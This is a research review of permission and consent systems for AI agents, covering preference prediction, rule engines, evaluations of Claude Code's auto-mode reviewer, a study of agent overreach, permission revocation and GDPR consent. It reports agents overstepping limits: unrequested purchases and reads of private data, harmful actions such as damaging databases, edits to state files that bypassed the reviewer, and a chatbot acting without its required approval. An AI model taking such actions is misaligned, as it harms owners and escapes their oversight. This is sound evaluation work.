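The software could turn its prediction into a rule, such as "shops may have my phone number for a delivery", and show it to Ilse. If she accepts the rule, ordinary code applies it from then on, so identical requests get identical answers. The prediction may be wrong, but she can see and correct it.

Alternatively, a model could make a new prediction for every request. It could then consider details that no rule mentions. But identical requests might get different answers, and Ilse couldn't check beforehand what the agent may share. Michael and Roesner criticise enforcement by language models for its low transparency and accountability, and this approach has the same weaknesses.

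*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a system that falls in between, a coding agent that uses a statistical formula to decide when to consult the programmer. The formula scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the programmer has refused similar ones. The formula is deterministic at any moment, but the software adjusts its weights after every decision, so an action that needed approval on Monday may run without a prompt on Friday. Programmers can inspect the weights, though a phone owner would probably learn little from them.

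### Learning from earlier answers and similar people

Wu and colleagues tested how well software can predict whether people will allow their data to be shared. They recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. In 20 questions, the assistant requested data for a task, and participants chose to always share each item, share it this time, refuse it this time, or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

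About 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91% withheld something necessary at least once. Sharing too much was the more common error. Participants shared about 78% of the unnecessary items they believed were needed, and more than a third of those they correctly recognised as unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, withholding a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time. Some of this "undersharing" was probably deliberate, since people may refuse to share data even when a task needs it.

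Wu and colleagues then combined two prediction methods. A language model used each person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. Collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products, matched each person with others who had given similar answers. The language model also received the filter's most confident recommendations. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, only slightly better than the language model alone (84.4%) or the filter alone (83.3%).

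The test included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may well be the hardest to predict. Of the 7,563 remaining decisions, 69% were "always", so a program that approved everything would have scored 69%. Without any earlier decisions from the person, the model scored slightly worse, at 66.9%. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the model got about 31% of the "never" answers wrong, while the program that approved everything would have got all of them wrong.

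Adding decisions from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%. Using the full history of 4 to 16 queries raised it to 85.1%. The better-known figure of 94.4% applies only to high-confidence predictions, which covered 25.9% of requests. A product that acted only on those would leave about 74% of requests to the user.

Some people and some types of data were much easier to predict than others. The model was right every time for 12.7% of people, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was always right about sharing fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have approved. Wrongly refusing to share payment details is safer than wrongly sharing them, but refusing this often would make a shopping agent nearly useless.

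All these figures measure agreement with people's answers, not whether those answers were wise, so a model that accurately imitates someone who shares too much will also share too much.

### What 15 errors in 100 decisions mean

In a typical 100 decisions from this test, people would allow about 69 and refuse 31. The model wrongly blocked 14.8% of the first group and wrongly allowed 15.2% of the second:

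69 × 0.148 ≈ 10 wrong blocks

31 × 0.152 ≈ 5 wrong allows

An agent that made 20 such decisions a day would share something against its owner's wishes about once a day.

Wrongly sharing information should count as a worse error than wrongly withholding it. If the software withholds Ilse's number from the florist, the order waits until she types it in, but if it gives her passport number to a shop, she can't get it back. She is also less likely to notice the second error, because the order goes through as usual. She would therefore correct a larger share of the wrong refusals than of the wrong disclosures, and software that learned from her corrections could gradually become too permissive.

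Let q be the chance that Ilse would say yes, A the cost of a wrong allow, B the cost of a wrong block and c the cost of asking her. If she answers prompts correctly, the software should

- allow without asking only if (1 − q) × A < c
- block without asking only if q × B < c
- ask in all other cases.

Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds of her time, a wrong block wastes one minute, and a wrong allow does harm equivalent to losing an hour. The software should then act without asking only if q is above 99.7%, when it should allow the request, or below 16.7%, when it should block it. A prediction that is 94.4% certain is therefore far too uncertain to release her passport number. For her taste in films, where a wrong allow might waste two minutes, anything above 91.7% would be enough. The confidence threshold should therefore vary with the kind of data.

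### When an earlier decision implies the new one

Flemings and colleagues designed a system called ARIEL, which decides a request only when an earlier decision logically settles it. The bank that already had approval for a full Social Security number, and then asked for part of it, is the simplest case. ARIEL handles others in five steps:

1. In advance, a language model uses the person's earlier decisions to build ladders. One ranks data from harmless to sensitive, and another ranks recipients from most to least trusted. Senders and terms of transfer have their own ladders. Where the decisions give no guidance, the model relies on general norms, such as trusting family more than acquaintances.
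2. When a request arrives, the software looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one of the five parts of a data flow.
3. The language model places the two differing values on the relevant ladder.
4. A fixed rule compares them. An earlier approval covers the new request if the new value is no higher on the ladder, and an earlier refusal covers it if the new value is no lower.
5. If several earlier decisions apply and disagree, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or none apply, the software asks the user.

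If Ilse has refused to tell a restaurant her street, the refusal also covers her full address. Her permission to give a restaurant her phone number doesn't cover her date of birth, which is more sensitive. It doesn't cover the florist's request either, because the recipient and purpose are different, so ARIEL would ask her.

Ilse could trace each automatic decision to her own earlier answers. The comparison in step 4 is deterministic, but a language model generates the ladders and the positions on them.

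Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers about voice assistants and about student records. For each person, ARIEL was given 60 earlier decisions and had to predict 10 more. They measured results with the F1 score, which is high only if most predicted approvals are correct and the system finds most of the real ones. Among the three large models they tried, the biggest improvement was GPT-5's on the student data. It scored 84.8% on approvals with ARIEL, compared with 74.4% without ARIEL when given the earlier decisions and the option to answer "undetermined". The paper reports this as a 40.6% reduction in error, because the gap to a perfect score fell from 25.6 points to 15.2. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, improved even more on the same data, from 63.4% to 80.4%.

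With GPT-5, ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while the model alone decided 2,961. When the researchers had GPT-5 answer every request, it scored 82.0% on those ARIEL could decide and 65.3% on the others. Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from recognising which requests to leave to the user, and its logic adds only a few points. Recognising those requests is still useful, because GPT-5 rarely abstained when it had the option.

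The researchers also examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Ten came from badly ordered ladders, often because a recipient such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the person's history. Five came from putting a value on the wrong rung, and five from people contradicting their own earlier answers. A single ladder can also be too simple, because someone might be more reluctant to tell a parent their income than their Social Security number, but feel the opposite about a friend.

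Sixty decisions is a lot to ask of a new owner. With 20 decisions, ARIEL's score on approvals fell by only 3.4 points in one test, but ARIEL was able to decide far fewer requests.

### Deciding from a short statement

A system can predict a user's answers from a written statement of their preferences, without a history of past decisions. In a study by Groschupp and colleagues, 307 smartphone users took a median of 8.3 minutes to describe their privacy preferences. They also made 14,682 decisions about what Android apps could access, which the researchers compared with a language model's choices.

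OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with individual users 66.5% of the time without the statements and only 70.4% of the time with them. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others. The statements that helped most described a firm policy that the person followed, such as granting whatever an app requests. Some of the people for whom agreement fell had made choices that contradicted their statements.

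When the model and the participants disagreed, the model's choice was sometimes the better one. Participants allowed 45% of the requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, while the model, using the participants' statements, refused about 87% of them. Participants later reviewed 611 disagreements along with the model's reasons, and preferred its choice in 49%. They accepted 60% of its choices that were stricter than their own, but only 27% of those that were more permissive. However, they had just read reasons for only the model's choice, so the 49% may partly reflect how persuasive those reasons were.

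Giving the model eight of each person's decisions didn't improve agreement, although the model wrongly granted permission less often. This seems to conflict with the 10.8-point gain Wu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the model in this study already had a statement of the person's preferences, whereas Wu's model started with only demographics and general attitudes. Wu's test also kept only answers that people were willing to make permanent.

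Groschupp and colleagues also tried separate confidence thresholds for allowing and blocking requests. When the model needed 100% confidence to allow a request but only 50% to block one, it decided 64.3% of requests and never wrongly allowed one. However, 30% of its decisions wrongly blocked a request. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same data, so the model might still wrongly allow some requests for new users. The method also needs a model whose confidence scores are informative. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people agreed with its choice, but GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship.

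The results look like this for 100 requests:

| Method | Decided by software | Errors | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all predictions | 100 | 5 wrong allows, 10 wrong blocks | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, high confidence only | 26 | 1 or 2 of either kind | 74 |
| Flemings and colleagues, GPT-5 on student data | 53 | About 7 of either kind | 47 |
| Groschupp and colleagues, separate thresholds | 64 | 0 wrong allows, 19 wrong blocks | 36 |

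The third row's error count was calculated from the published F1 scores. The table shows how much work each method would leave for the owner, but it doesn't rank the methods, because the studies used different questions and people.

### When approval is only a habit

Predicting a user's answers from earlier ones assumes that the earlier answers reflect what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against that assumption, and its 18 interviews show that deadlines and habit, as well as tiredness, can influence how people answer. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike.

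A record of clicks doesn't show whether the owner thought about each approval. If the software learns from approvals that nobody thought about, it will approve more requests automatically, and the owner will see fewer prompts that might reveal the mistake. Hedwig, for example, infers that a programmer wants fewer interruptions once they have approved at least 90% of actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites figures showing that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, so a typical user could pass Hedwig's threshold without reading any of them. Approvals can also be wrong. The same study notes that people in Yan's experiment explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

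The accuracy figures from Wu and colleagues don't establish how accurate predictions would be in a product, which would have to learn from choices users make in a hurry over months. The study's participants had good reason to pay attention. The study began with questions about privacy, included a warning in every permission question that the assistant might collect unnecessary data, and took about 18 minutes.

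One response is to weight approvals differently. Hedwig already records how carefully a programmer reviews changes. A phone could at least ignore an approval given half a second after a long prompt appears, since nobody could read the prompt that fast.

Response time is hard to interpret. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people made visual comparisons. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, so timing added information. But the quick answers in the experiment came from easy questions, whereas a quick approval on a phone may come from someone who didn't read the prompt. Some approvals are therefore too quick to count as evidence, but a slower one may not have been considered either.

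Refusals probably deserve more weight than approvals. Habit and hurry both favour "Allow", so someone who taps "Refuse" has usually noticed something.

A better approach is for the software to use past approvals to suggest a rule, but never to create one without the user's agreement. After Ilse has approved nine small orders from the same shop, her software could ask, "Allow orders under €30 from this shop from now on?" It could ask in the evening rather than between patients. If she agrees, she gets a visible rule that ordinary code applies, and her monthly limit still holds. Hedwig has parts of this design. Before saving a rule that a programmer has typed, it shows the programmer how it interpreted the rule. It also checks hard limits before learned preferences and lets programmers withdraw a learned preference. However, Shukla and colleagues have tested it only on invented histories, so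 nobody knows how well it learns from real people, who are sometimes tired when they answer.

Ilse might approve the proposed rule without reading it, too, but she would be answering one question with a stated limit instead of having the software draw its own conclusion from nine taps. The software could also occasionally ask about an order that the rule already allows, much as Flemings and colleagues suggest doing to detect changes in a person's preferences. If she refuses one, the software should stop using the rule until she reviews it.

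## Testing whether the rules protect the user

Suppose Ilse's agent tries to add insurance to a train ticket. Her software finds the right rule, returns "ask" and shows her a clear prompt, and she taps "Accept" on her way to the next patient. The rule engine worked, but she still bought insurance she didn't want. With another product she might never see the prompt, because the company uses a model to answer some requests for her. A tester therefore has to check separately whether the engine applies the rules correctly, whether users get fewer unwanted actions, and whether a product follows its own settings.

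### How well ConLeash applies its rules

ConLeash compares each tool call with what the user has already approved. Li and colleagues tested it on 984 scripted agent sessions containing 3,538 calls. The sessions use 13 MCP servers, including ones for Slack and Gmail. In 203 sessions the agent stays within the user's approvals, in 640 it goes beyond them, and in 141 it breaks an absolute prohibition. For each call, ConLeash had to allow it, ask the user or block it.

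ConLeash chose correctly for 98.2% of calls and caught all 1,440 calls that went beyond an approval. Its errors were mainly needless prompts and failures to catch prohibited calls. But small error rates add up over a session. ConLeash got every call right in 96.1% of the sessions that used one server and in 82.6% of those that used several. If errors occurred at random in 1.8% of calls, about 30% of 20-call errands would contain at least one error.

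A language model wrote the sessions, a program checked their format, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers produced the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure. The score is therefore good evidence that the software follows its design, including the step most likely to fail, in which a language model translates each call into four parts. It gives little evidence about whether the design is right. For example, none of the four parts is a price, so a benchmark built on them will rarely mark an order as wrong for costing too much.

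In the test, comparing a call with the rules took 8.2 milliseconds, but translating the call took 4.69 seconds. Translation would take about a minute and a half for an errand of 20 calls, unless the software could reuse earlier results.

#### Fifty real sessions

Li and colleagues also collected 50 sessions in which six developers at two companies used a coding agent for their daily work. They labelled 291 of the 1,435 calls as boundary crossings, meaning calls that went beyond what the user had approved earlier. They then replayed the sessions through different permission systems. ConLeash caught 278 crossings (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six (2.1%), and an "Always allow" setting caught none.

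That last comparison is weaker evidence against auto mode than it looks, because the labels follow ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. In one session, the agent had permission to work in a folder called `projectA` and later deleted a folder in `projectB`. Under ConLeash's definition, the deletion crossed a boundary. Auto mode treats it as an ordinary local file operation and doesn't track which project the user had approved. Anthropic built auto mode to spare users from approving harmless actions one by one, and Li and colleagues say the low score reflects that purpose rather than a defect.

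The comparison also counts only the crossings each system caught. A program that prompted the user for every call would catch all 291, but it would also prompt for 1,144 calls that didn't need it. Judging whether ConLeash would suit these developers would also require knowing how often it would have interrupted them unnecessarily.

### One reviewer, four different scores

Several groups have tested auto mode, and their results range from nearly useless to fairly good:

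| Test | What auto mode should have stopped | Share it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' real sessions | Calls beyond an earlier approval | 2.1% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | Actions that exceeded an unclear request | 19.0% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | Actions that had gone too far | 83% |
| Anthropic's study of paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests for work on computer systems, written to leave the target, the risk or the extent of the possible damage unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the reviewer, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review. Among the other 160 actions, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

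The gap was worst in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources, where auto mode missed 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, agents got the same result by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. Those edits never reached the reviewer, so a better reviewer would not have helped.

Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since Ji and colleagues published in April. Working with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before the changes and 7% after. These figures don't replace the 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks, because deliberate attacks and vague requests are different problems. A personal assistant probably encounters vague requests more often than deliberate attacks.

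### Yan's experiment with standing rules

An engine that correctly decides to ask the owner still does not protect the owner if they always agree. Yan tested the whole arrangement with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

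Each participant used one of three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule in advance for each of Yan's four categories.

| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
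| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 extra unwanted actions per person. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review (range 3.2 to 25.8). Making several comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so Yan also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. After the correction, only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant.

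The rules also didn't save much effort. They cut prompts by 7.1 per person compared with approving everything, but five of those prompts were for actions outside all four categories, which ran automatically regardless of the participant's answers. The answers themselves removed only about two prompts per person, and once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

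#### Where the overreach got through

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules therefore left most decisions to later prompts.

The group faced 245 overreach actions in total, seven for each person:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
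| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and 33 of the 35 participants approved at least one. "Never" worked every time, but it also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

Private information was the exception. Both actions in that category were overreach, so answering "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they couldn't have known this when they answered. But when prompted, 65% of those asked let the assistant read their bank transactions and 74% let it read their private messages.

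### Why people with rules approved more

The experiment can't establish the cause, since Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. The published counts do weaken several explanations, though.

Perhaps the stricter people had already answered "never", so the more relaxed ones saw the prompts. This selection must explain some of the high approval rate, but it can't explain the overall result, because an action that a "never" rule stops also counts as blocked. Participants approved 133 of all 245 overreach actions at a prompt, or 54%. That is higher than the 40% in the group asked to approve each action, even with every "never" counted as a refusal and the 15 automatic actions left out.

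Consent fatigue doesn't explain the results well either. The group with the most prompts refused the most overreach, and people with standing rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the per-action group. These averages cover different mixes of easy and hard requests, but they don't suggest that people were unusually hasty.

Some overreach was arguably helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people with standing rules who saw that prompt. Excluding that call, the approval rates at prompts are 32% for per-action approval, 40% for model review and 61% for standing rules, so the gap remains.

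Participants' existing preferences do not seem to fully explain why they approved these actions. Before the simulated day, they had said how they would want an assistant to handle eight similar cases. People with standing rules saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. When Yan accounted for earlier preferences, approval was still 19.5 points higher with standing rules than with model review.

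One remaining possibility is that setting rules reassured people. An owner who has just told the software to be careful may assume that anything it shows them has already been checked. This would explain the pattern, but there is little evidence for it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, which mainly shows that feeling in control is a poor measure of protection.

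#### Limits of the experiment

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the standing-rules group, which had fewer people than the others. The original random sample had 34 people approving each action, 44 with model review and 16 with standing rules. The later additions didn't create the effect, because standing rules did even worse in that original sample than in the full one, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval and 19.0 points less than model review.

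However, only 16 of those 94 people ended up with standing rules. If the software gave each design an equal chance, about 31 should have, and so large a shortfall would rarely happen by chance. More people may have given up at the extra step of setting rules. Those who stayed could differ from the other groups, for example by being more willing to accept whatever the screen proposed.

The model-review group also had an unusually good reviewer, which sent all seven overreach actions to the user. Yan generated the reviewer's decisions beforehand, so the experiment compares how people answered prompts and doesn't test whether a model notices overreach. A reviewer that let some overreach through would have narrowed or closed the gap with standing rules.

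The participants had no money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. They might have objected more to a real lounge pass charged to their own cards, but they might have approved more requests carelessly after a month of real prompts. The four categories were also broad, and more people might have chosen "allow" or "never" if they could have set a price limit or named a recipient, as Ilse did.

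The evidence for model review is clearer in records from real use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Claude Code took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was as serious as damaging a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

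### Checking products against their settings

Yan's prompts always appeared when the rule called for them. Michael and Roesner found commercial products less predictable when they tested five agents in late May and early June 2026. They started with a clean account or computer, looked through the menus, granted a few permissions and gave the agent ordinary tasks, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each setting in a new session, then withdrew the permissions.

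| Agent | Permission settings | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, needs approval, blocked | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on a computer | Access to a folder | It asked for permission during the session, including before deleting files |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for connected services | It asked every time |
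| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Automatic review on or off | Review was off by default, and applied to every tool when on |

The clearest mismatch between a setting and what happened came when the Claude chatbot created an email draft without approval. Michael and Roesner could see the messages the chatbot sent to its tools, and the one that created the draft was labelled `approvalRequired: false`. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

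ChatGPT's chat and agent modes differed, so an owner who had tested only chat mode would have misjudged what the product would do. In agent mode, the model could open Gmail in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and there was no permission to set. ChatGPT did once act more strictly than its settings required, when it refused to send an email whose text resembled a prompt injection.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals for low user effort, formally defined rules, and deterministic enforcement. Twelve aimed for low effort, eleven for formal rules, and twelve for deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. None included a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Six didn't state which attacks or failures they were meant to prevent, so a tester would first have to decide what counted as a failure.

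#### What has changed since June

The biggest change is that Anthropic has made automatic review the normal way to use its products. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would do the same for most Claude apps on those plans. The company now describes the review publicly, which removes some of the secrecy that Michael and Roesner criticised. But if owners never open the settings, a model now judges actions that they used to be asked about.

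The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that, from version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, or in manual mode if auto mode isn't available. Two people with the same version could see different behaviour, so a tester has to record the mode as well as the version.

Mistaken approvals in Claude's email connection could also do more harm now because, according to TechRadar, Claude can send Gmail messages as well as draft them. Descriptions of the setting have changed little. A help page from Anthropic still lists "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for organisations, and Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* states that Claude asks for approval by default before doing anything. Michael and Roesner's test showed that in June and July the setting did not work as those pages describe, and only a repeat of that test would show whether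 Anthropic has fixed it.

OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automatic review over the summer, so older results for Codex may not apply either. The finding about ChatGPT's agent mode is now six months old and also needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

### Measures to report together

Almost any permission system can look good on one number. Blocking everything stops all overreach, and allowing everything eliminates prompts. Yan therefore reported the overreach blocked alongside the required actions completed. A fuller test would report these measures side by side:

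| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unwanted actions that took effect, as a share of those attempted | Whether the owner was protected, whatever the engine decided |
| Required actions completed | Whether the protection came from blocking useful work |
| How each unwanted action got through: an "allow" rule, the owner's approval, a wrong label or an unchecked route | Which part needs fixing |
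| Share of actions that reached the check | Gaps like the file edits that auto mode's reviewer never saw |
| Prompts, and total time including setup | Whether the rules saved effort or only moved it |
| Unwanted actions the owner could trace and undo | How much lasting harm the failures did |
| Results under each setting, with the version, mode and date | Whether the product matched its own labels |

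The fifth row should also separate prompts that the owner's answers removed from those that the designer removed for everyone. Otherwise, the rules would seem to have caused Yan's 7.1 fewer prompts. The sixth row covers tracing as well as undo because *Let the Agent Do It?* found that users also care whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

A tester also has to define "unwanted", and at least three definitions are defensible. Yan counted anything the task did not require, and Li and colleagues counted anything beyond an earlier approval. The owner could also judge each action afterwards, as on Yan's final screen, which listed every action that had run and offered "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" and "Not sure". Reporting the owner's verdicts next to the other counts would show how much of the overreach people regretted.

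Finally, a test that finds no failures needs many trials to show that the failure rate is low. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred purchases without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode, which suggests a rate below about 0.4% for attacks of that kind. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 72, and the limit rises to about 4%.

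## Withdrawing permission and meeting the legal test of consent

A test shows an agent's permissions on one day, but permissions tend to grow. If Ilse taps "Always allow" twice a week, she will have about a hundred lasting permissions after a year, and few people could list theirs. Some of her rules also widen without another tap. A rule about "friends" covers more people as her list grows, a rule about shops she has used covers each new shop she buys from, and an old answer can cover a tool that didn't exist when she gave it. Writing for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that changing access permissions may create security risks. He advises people to check regularly that theirs are still right.

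### What withdrawal has to reach

Suppose Ilse connected her agent to her email in March and wants to end its access in October. Changing one setting to "Never" can leave a lot behind:

| What remains | Why it survives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exceptions | She created them one prompt at a time | Removing every rule that gives the same access |
| Open sessions and scheduled jobs | They may keep a copy of the old permission | Checking the current rules before every call |
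| The access key | Her mail company issued it to the agent's company | Cancelling it in the mail account's settings |
| Copies in the agent's memory and on its maker's servers | The agent saved them while it had access | Deleting them there |
| Messages and files already sent | Other people have them | Usually nothing |

The exceptions matter most in software where the most specific rule takes precedence, because an old "always allow" for one colleague would override the new "Never". The software should therefore show her the exceptions when she withdraws a permission, and remove any she doesn't choose to keep.

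People withdrawing permission can easily forget the access key. When Ilse signs in to her mail through the agent, the mail company gives the agent's company a key called an access token. It typically expires within hours, but a second, longer-lived key lets the agent's company get new ones without asking her. Deleting the agent's app from her phone may not cancel either key. Cancelling them in her mail account is more reliable, because the mail company then refuses the agent's requests even if the agent's software is faulty. Some services still accept the last short-lived key until it expires, so a good confirmation would state when access will end.

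Ilse also needs a button for all this, because an instruction typed in the chat may not stop the agent, as Summer Yue found.

#### What proposed systems and products allow

Researchers have paid little attention to how users withdraw permission. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposed systems they surveyed, including AC4A and Progent, clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of the others allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help someone who wants to stop a long job halfway through. Two more learn rules from the user's answers but give the user no way to prevent or reverse this learning.

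Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork gave users no way within the app to revoke its permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them from the app's history. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were using the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. They tested Cowork in May and June 2026, and Anthropic has since changed how its apps review actions, so the current version may behave differently. An owner can check by withdrawing access to a folder of unimportant files, reopening an old session and asking for one of the files.

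Cowork may not be unusual. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents in which Zhang and Wang found missing or deceptive options for revoking permission.

### Permissions that end by themselves

Expiry dates remove permissions that the owner has forgotten, but renewing the rest takes attention. With N permissions that each last T months, the owner must answer 12N/T renewal questions a year. If Ilse's hundred permissions each lasted one month, she would get 1,200 questions a year, or more than three a day. Even at six months, she would get 200 a year, or about four a week.

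Most of these questions are avoidable. A permission for one job can end with the job, and one that the agent hasn't used for three months can lapse without a question. If Ilse needs it again, the next call will trigger a prompt. Similarly, Android has since version 11 removed sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. Ilse would then need to renew only the permissions that the agent still uses, and the software could present those in one list.

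An expired "allow" should become "ask", but a "never" should last until Ilse changes it. If "never send files from Patients" lapsed after six months, the agent would gain access because she had done nothing.

A change in a tool can also make an old answer unreliable. Suppose a calendar tool that only read appointments gains a function for inviting guests. The software can detect this if it stores a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input format, and compares it each time the agent connects. If the fingerprint has changed, the software should recategorize the tool. If the new version adds a category, such as sending, the software should pause the old permission until Ilse answers a question about the addition. A corrected spelling mistake shouldn't trigger a prompt.

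The fingerprint covers only what the developer publishes about the tool. If the tool's code starts uploading files but its description stays the same, the comparison will not detect the change. Limits on outgoing connections are a better defence against that.

### A record the owner can use

To withdraw a permission sensibly, Ilse has to know what it allowed. A useful record links the question she saw to everything that followed from her answer:

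```
Question    "May it pass on your personal details?"
            Version 3, in Dutch, no answer selected beforehand
Answer      "Only what a job needs, to whoever is doing the job."
            4 March
Rule        Shops may have: name, delivery address
            Ends after three months without use
Decisions   9 May    address to stationery shop, for an order     allowed
            9 May    date of birth to the same shop               blocked
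            20 July  address to bicycle shop, for an order        allowed
Withdrawn   12 October
```

The exact wording of the question matters because a later version might include an example that would have changed her answer. The rule shows whether the software understood her, and the decisions show which companies have her address. With this record, she would know on 12 October to write to two shops, rather than only being able to stop future sharing.

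The record needs protection too, since it reveals where Ilse shops and whom she writes to. It can show that a shop received her address without including the address. The agent should not be able to edit the record, and old decisions should be removed once they are no longer useful for a dispute or a deletion request.

### Whether "may share my data" is valid consent

Companies that handle Ilse's data in Belgium must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must also be able to prove that the person consented, which is another reason to keep the record.

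A permission setting is different from legal consent. Consent is one of several grounds on which a company may use personal data. A restaurant can use Ilse's name and phone number because it needs them for the booking she asked for. Likewise, the agent's company may not need separate consent for some of the work she requests. It needs consent or another legal ground for anything beyond that work, such as using her messages for advertising.

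If a company relies on consent, a single "yes" to "May it share my data?" almost certainly falls short. The answer isn't specific, because it names no purpose and covers giving a shop a passport number as well as giving a restaurant a phone number. It is hardly informed either, because the agent chooses many of the recipients after the user answers. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a call for evidence, opened in October, in which the ICO questions whether a general explanation before a task is enough, since the sources and recipients of data can change on every run. Although the UK has left the EU, its data protection law is still close to the GDPR.

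Whether Ilse's consent is freely given depends on what happens if she refuses. If the agent won't answer messages unless she also lets the company that makes it train models on them, her consent is probably invalid, because answering messages doesn't require training. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so the company fails this requirement if she can grant access with one tap but has to uninstall the app to withdraw it.

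Ilse's own rule comes closer to the standard. It pairs each type of company with a few details and applies only to an order or booking, so she can tell what will happen to her data. Health data requires more than this, because consent to its use must be explicit.

Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, sees a deeper conflict, because privacy laws assume that purposes are known in advance, while an agent works out its own steps towards an open-ended goal. One answer is for the agent to ask for consent again as it works. The ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps would add "friction" but suggests that they may be necessary. The evidence on consent fatigue is a strong objection to relying on them, since a company could collect a hundred well-documented approvals from someone who had read none of them. It would probably be better to agree on a narrow list of permissions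 beforehand, ask again only when the agent needs a new type of data or recipient, and report everything else in a notification that needs no answer.

### The other people in the messages

Ilse's mailbox contains other people's information, and her permission doesn't determine their rights over it. The GDPR exempts private individuals who handle data for purely personal purposes, so it doesn't govern how she reads her brother's messages. The company whose agent reads them isn't exempt and needs its own legal ground for doing so. Ilse isn't exempt either when she writes to patients, because she is then acting professionally and is herself responsible for their health data.

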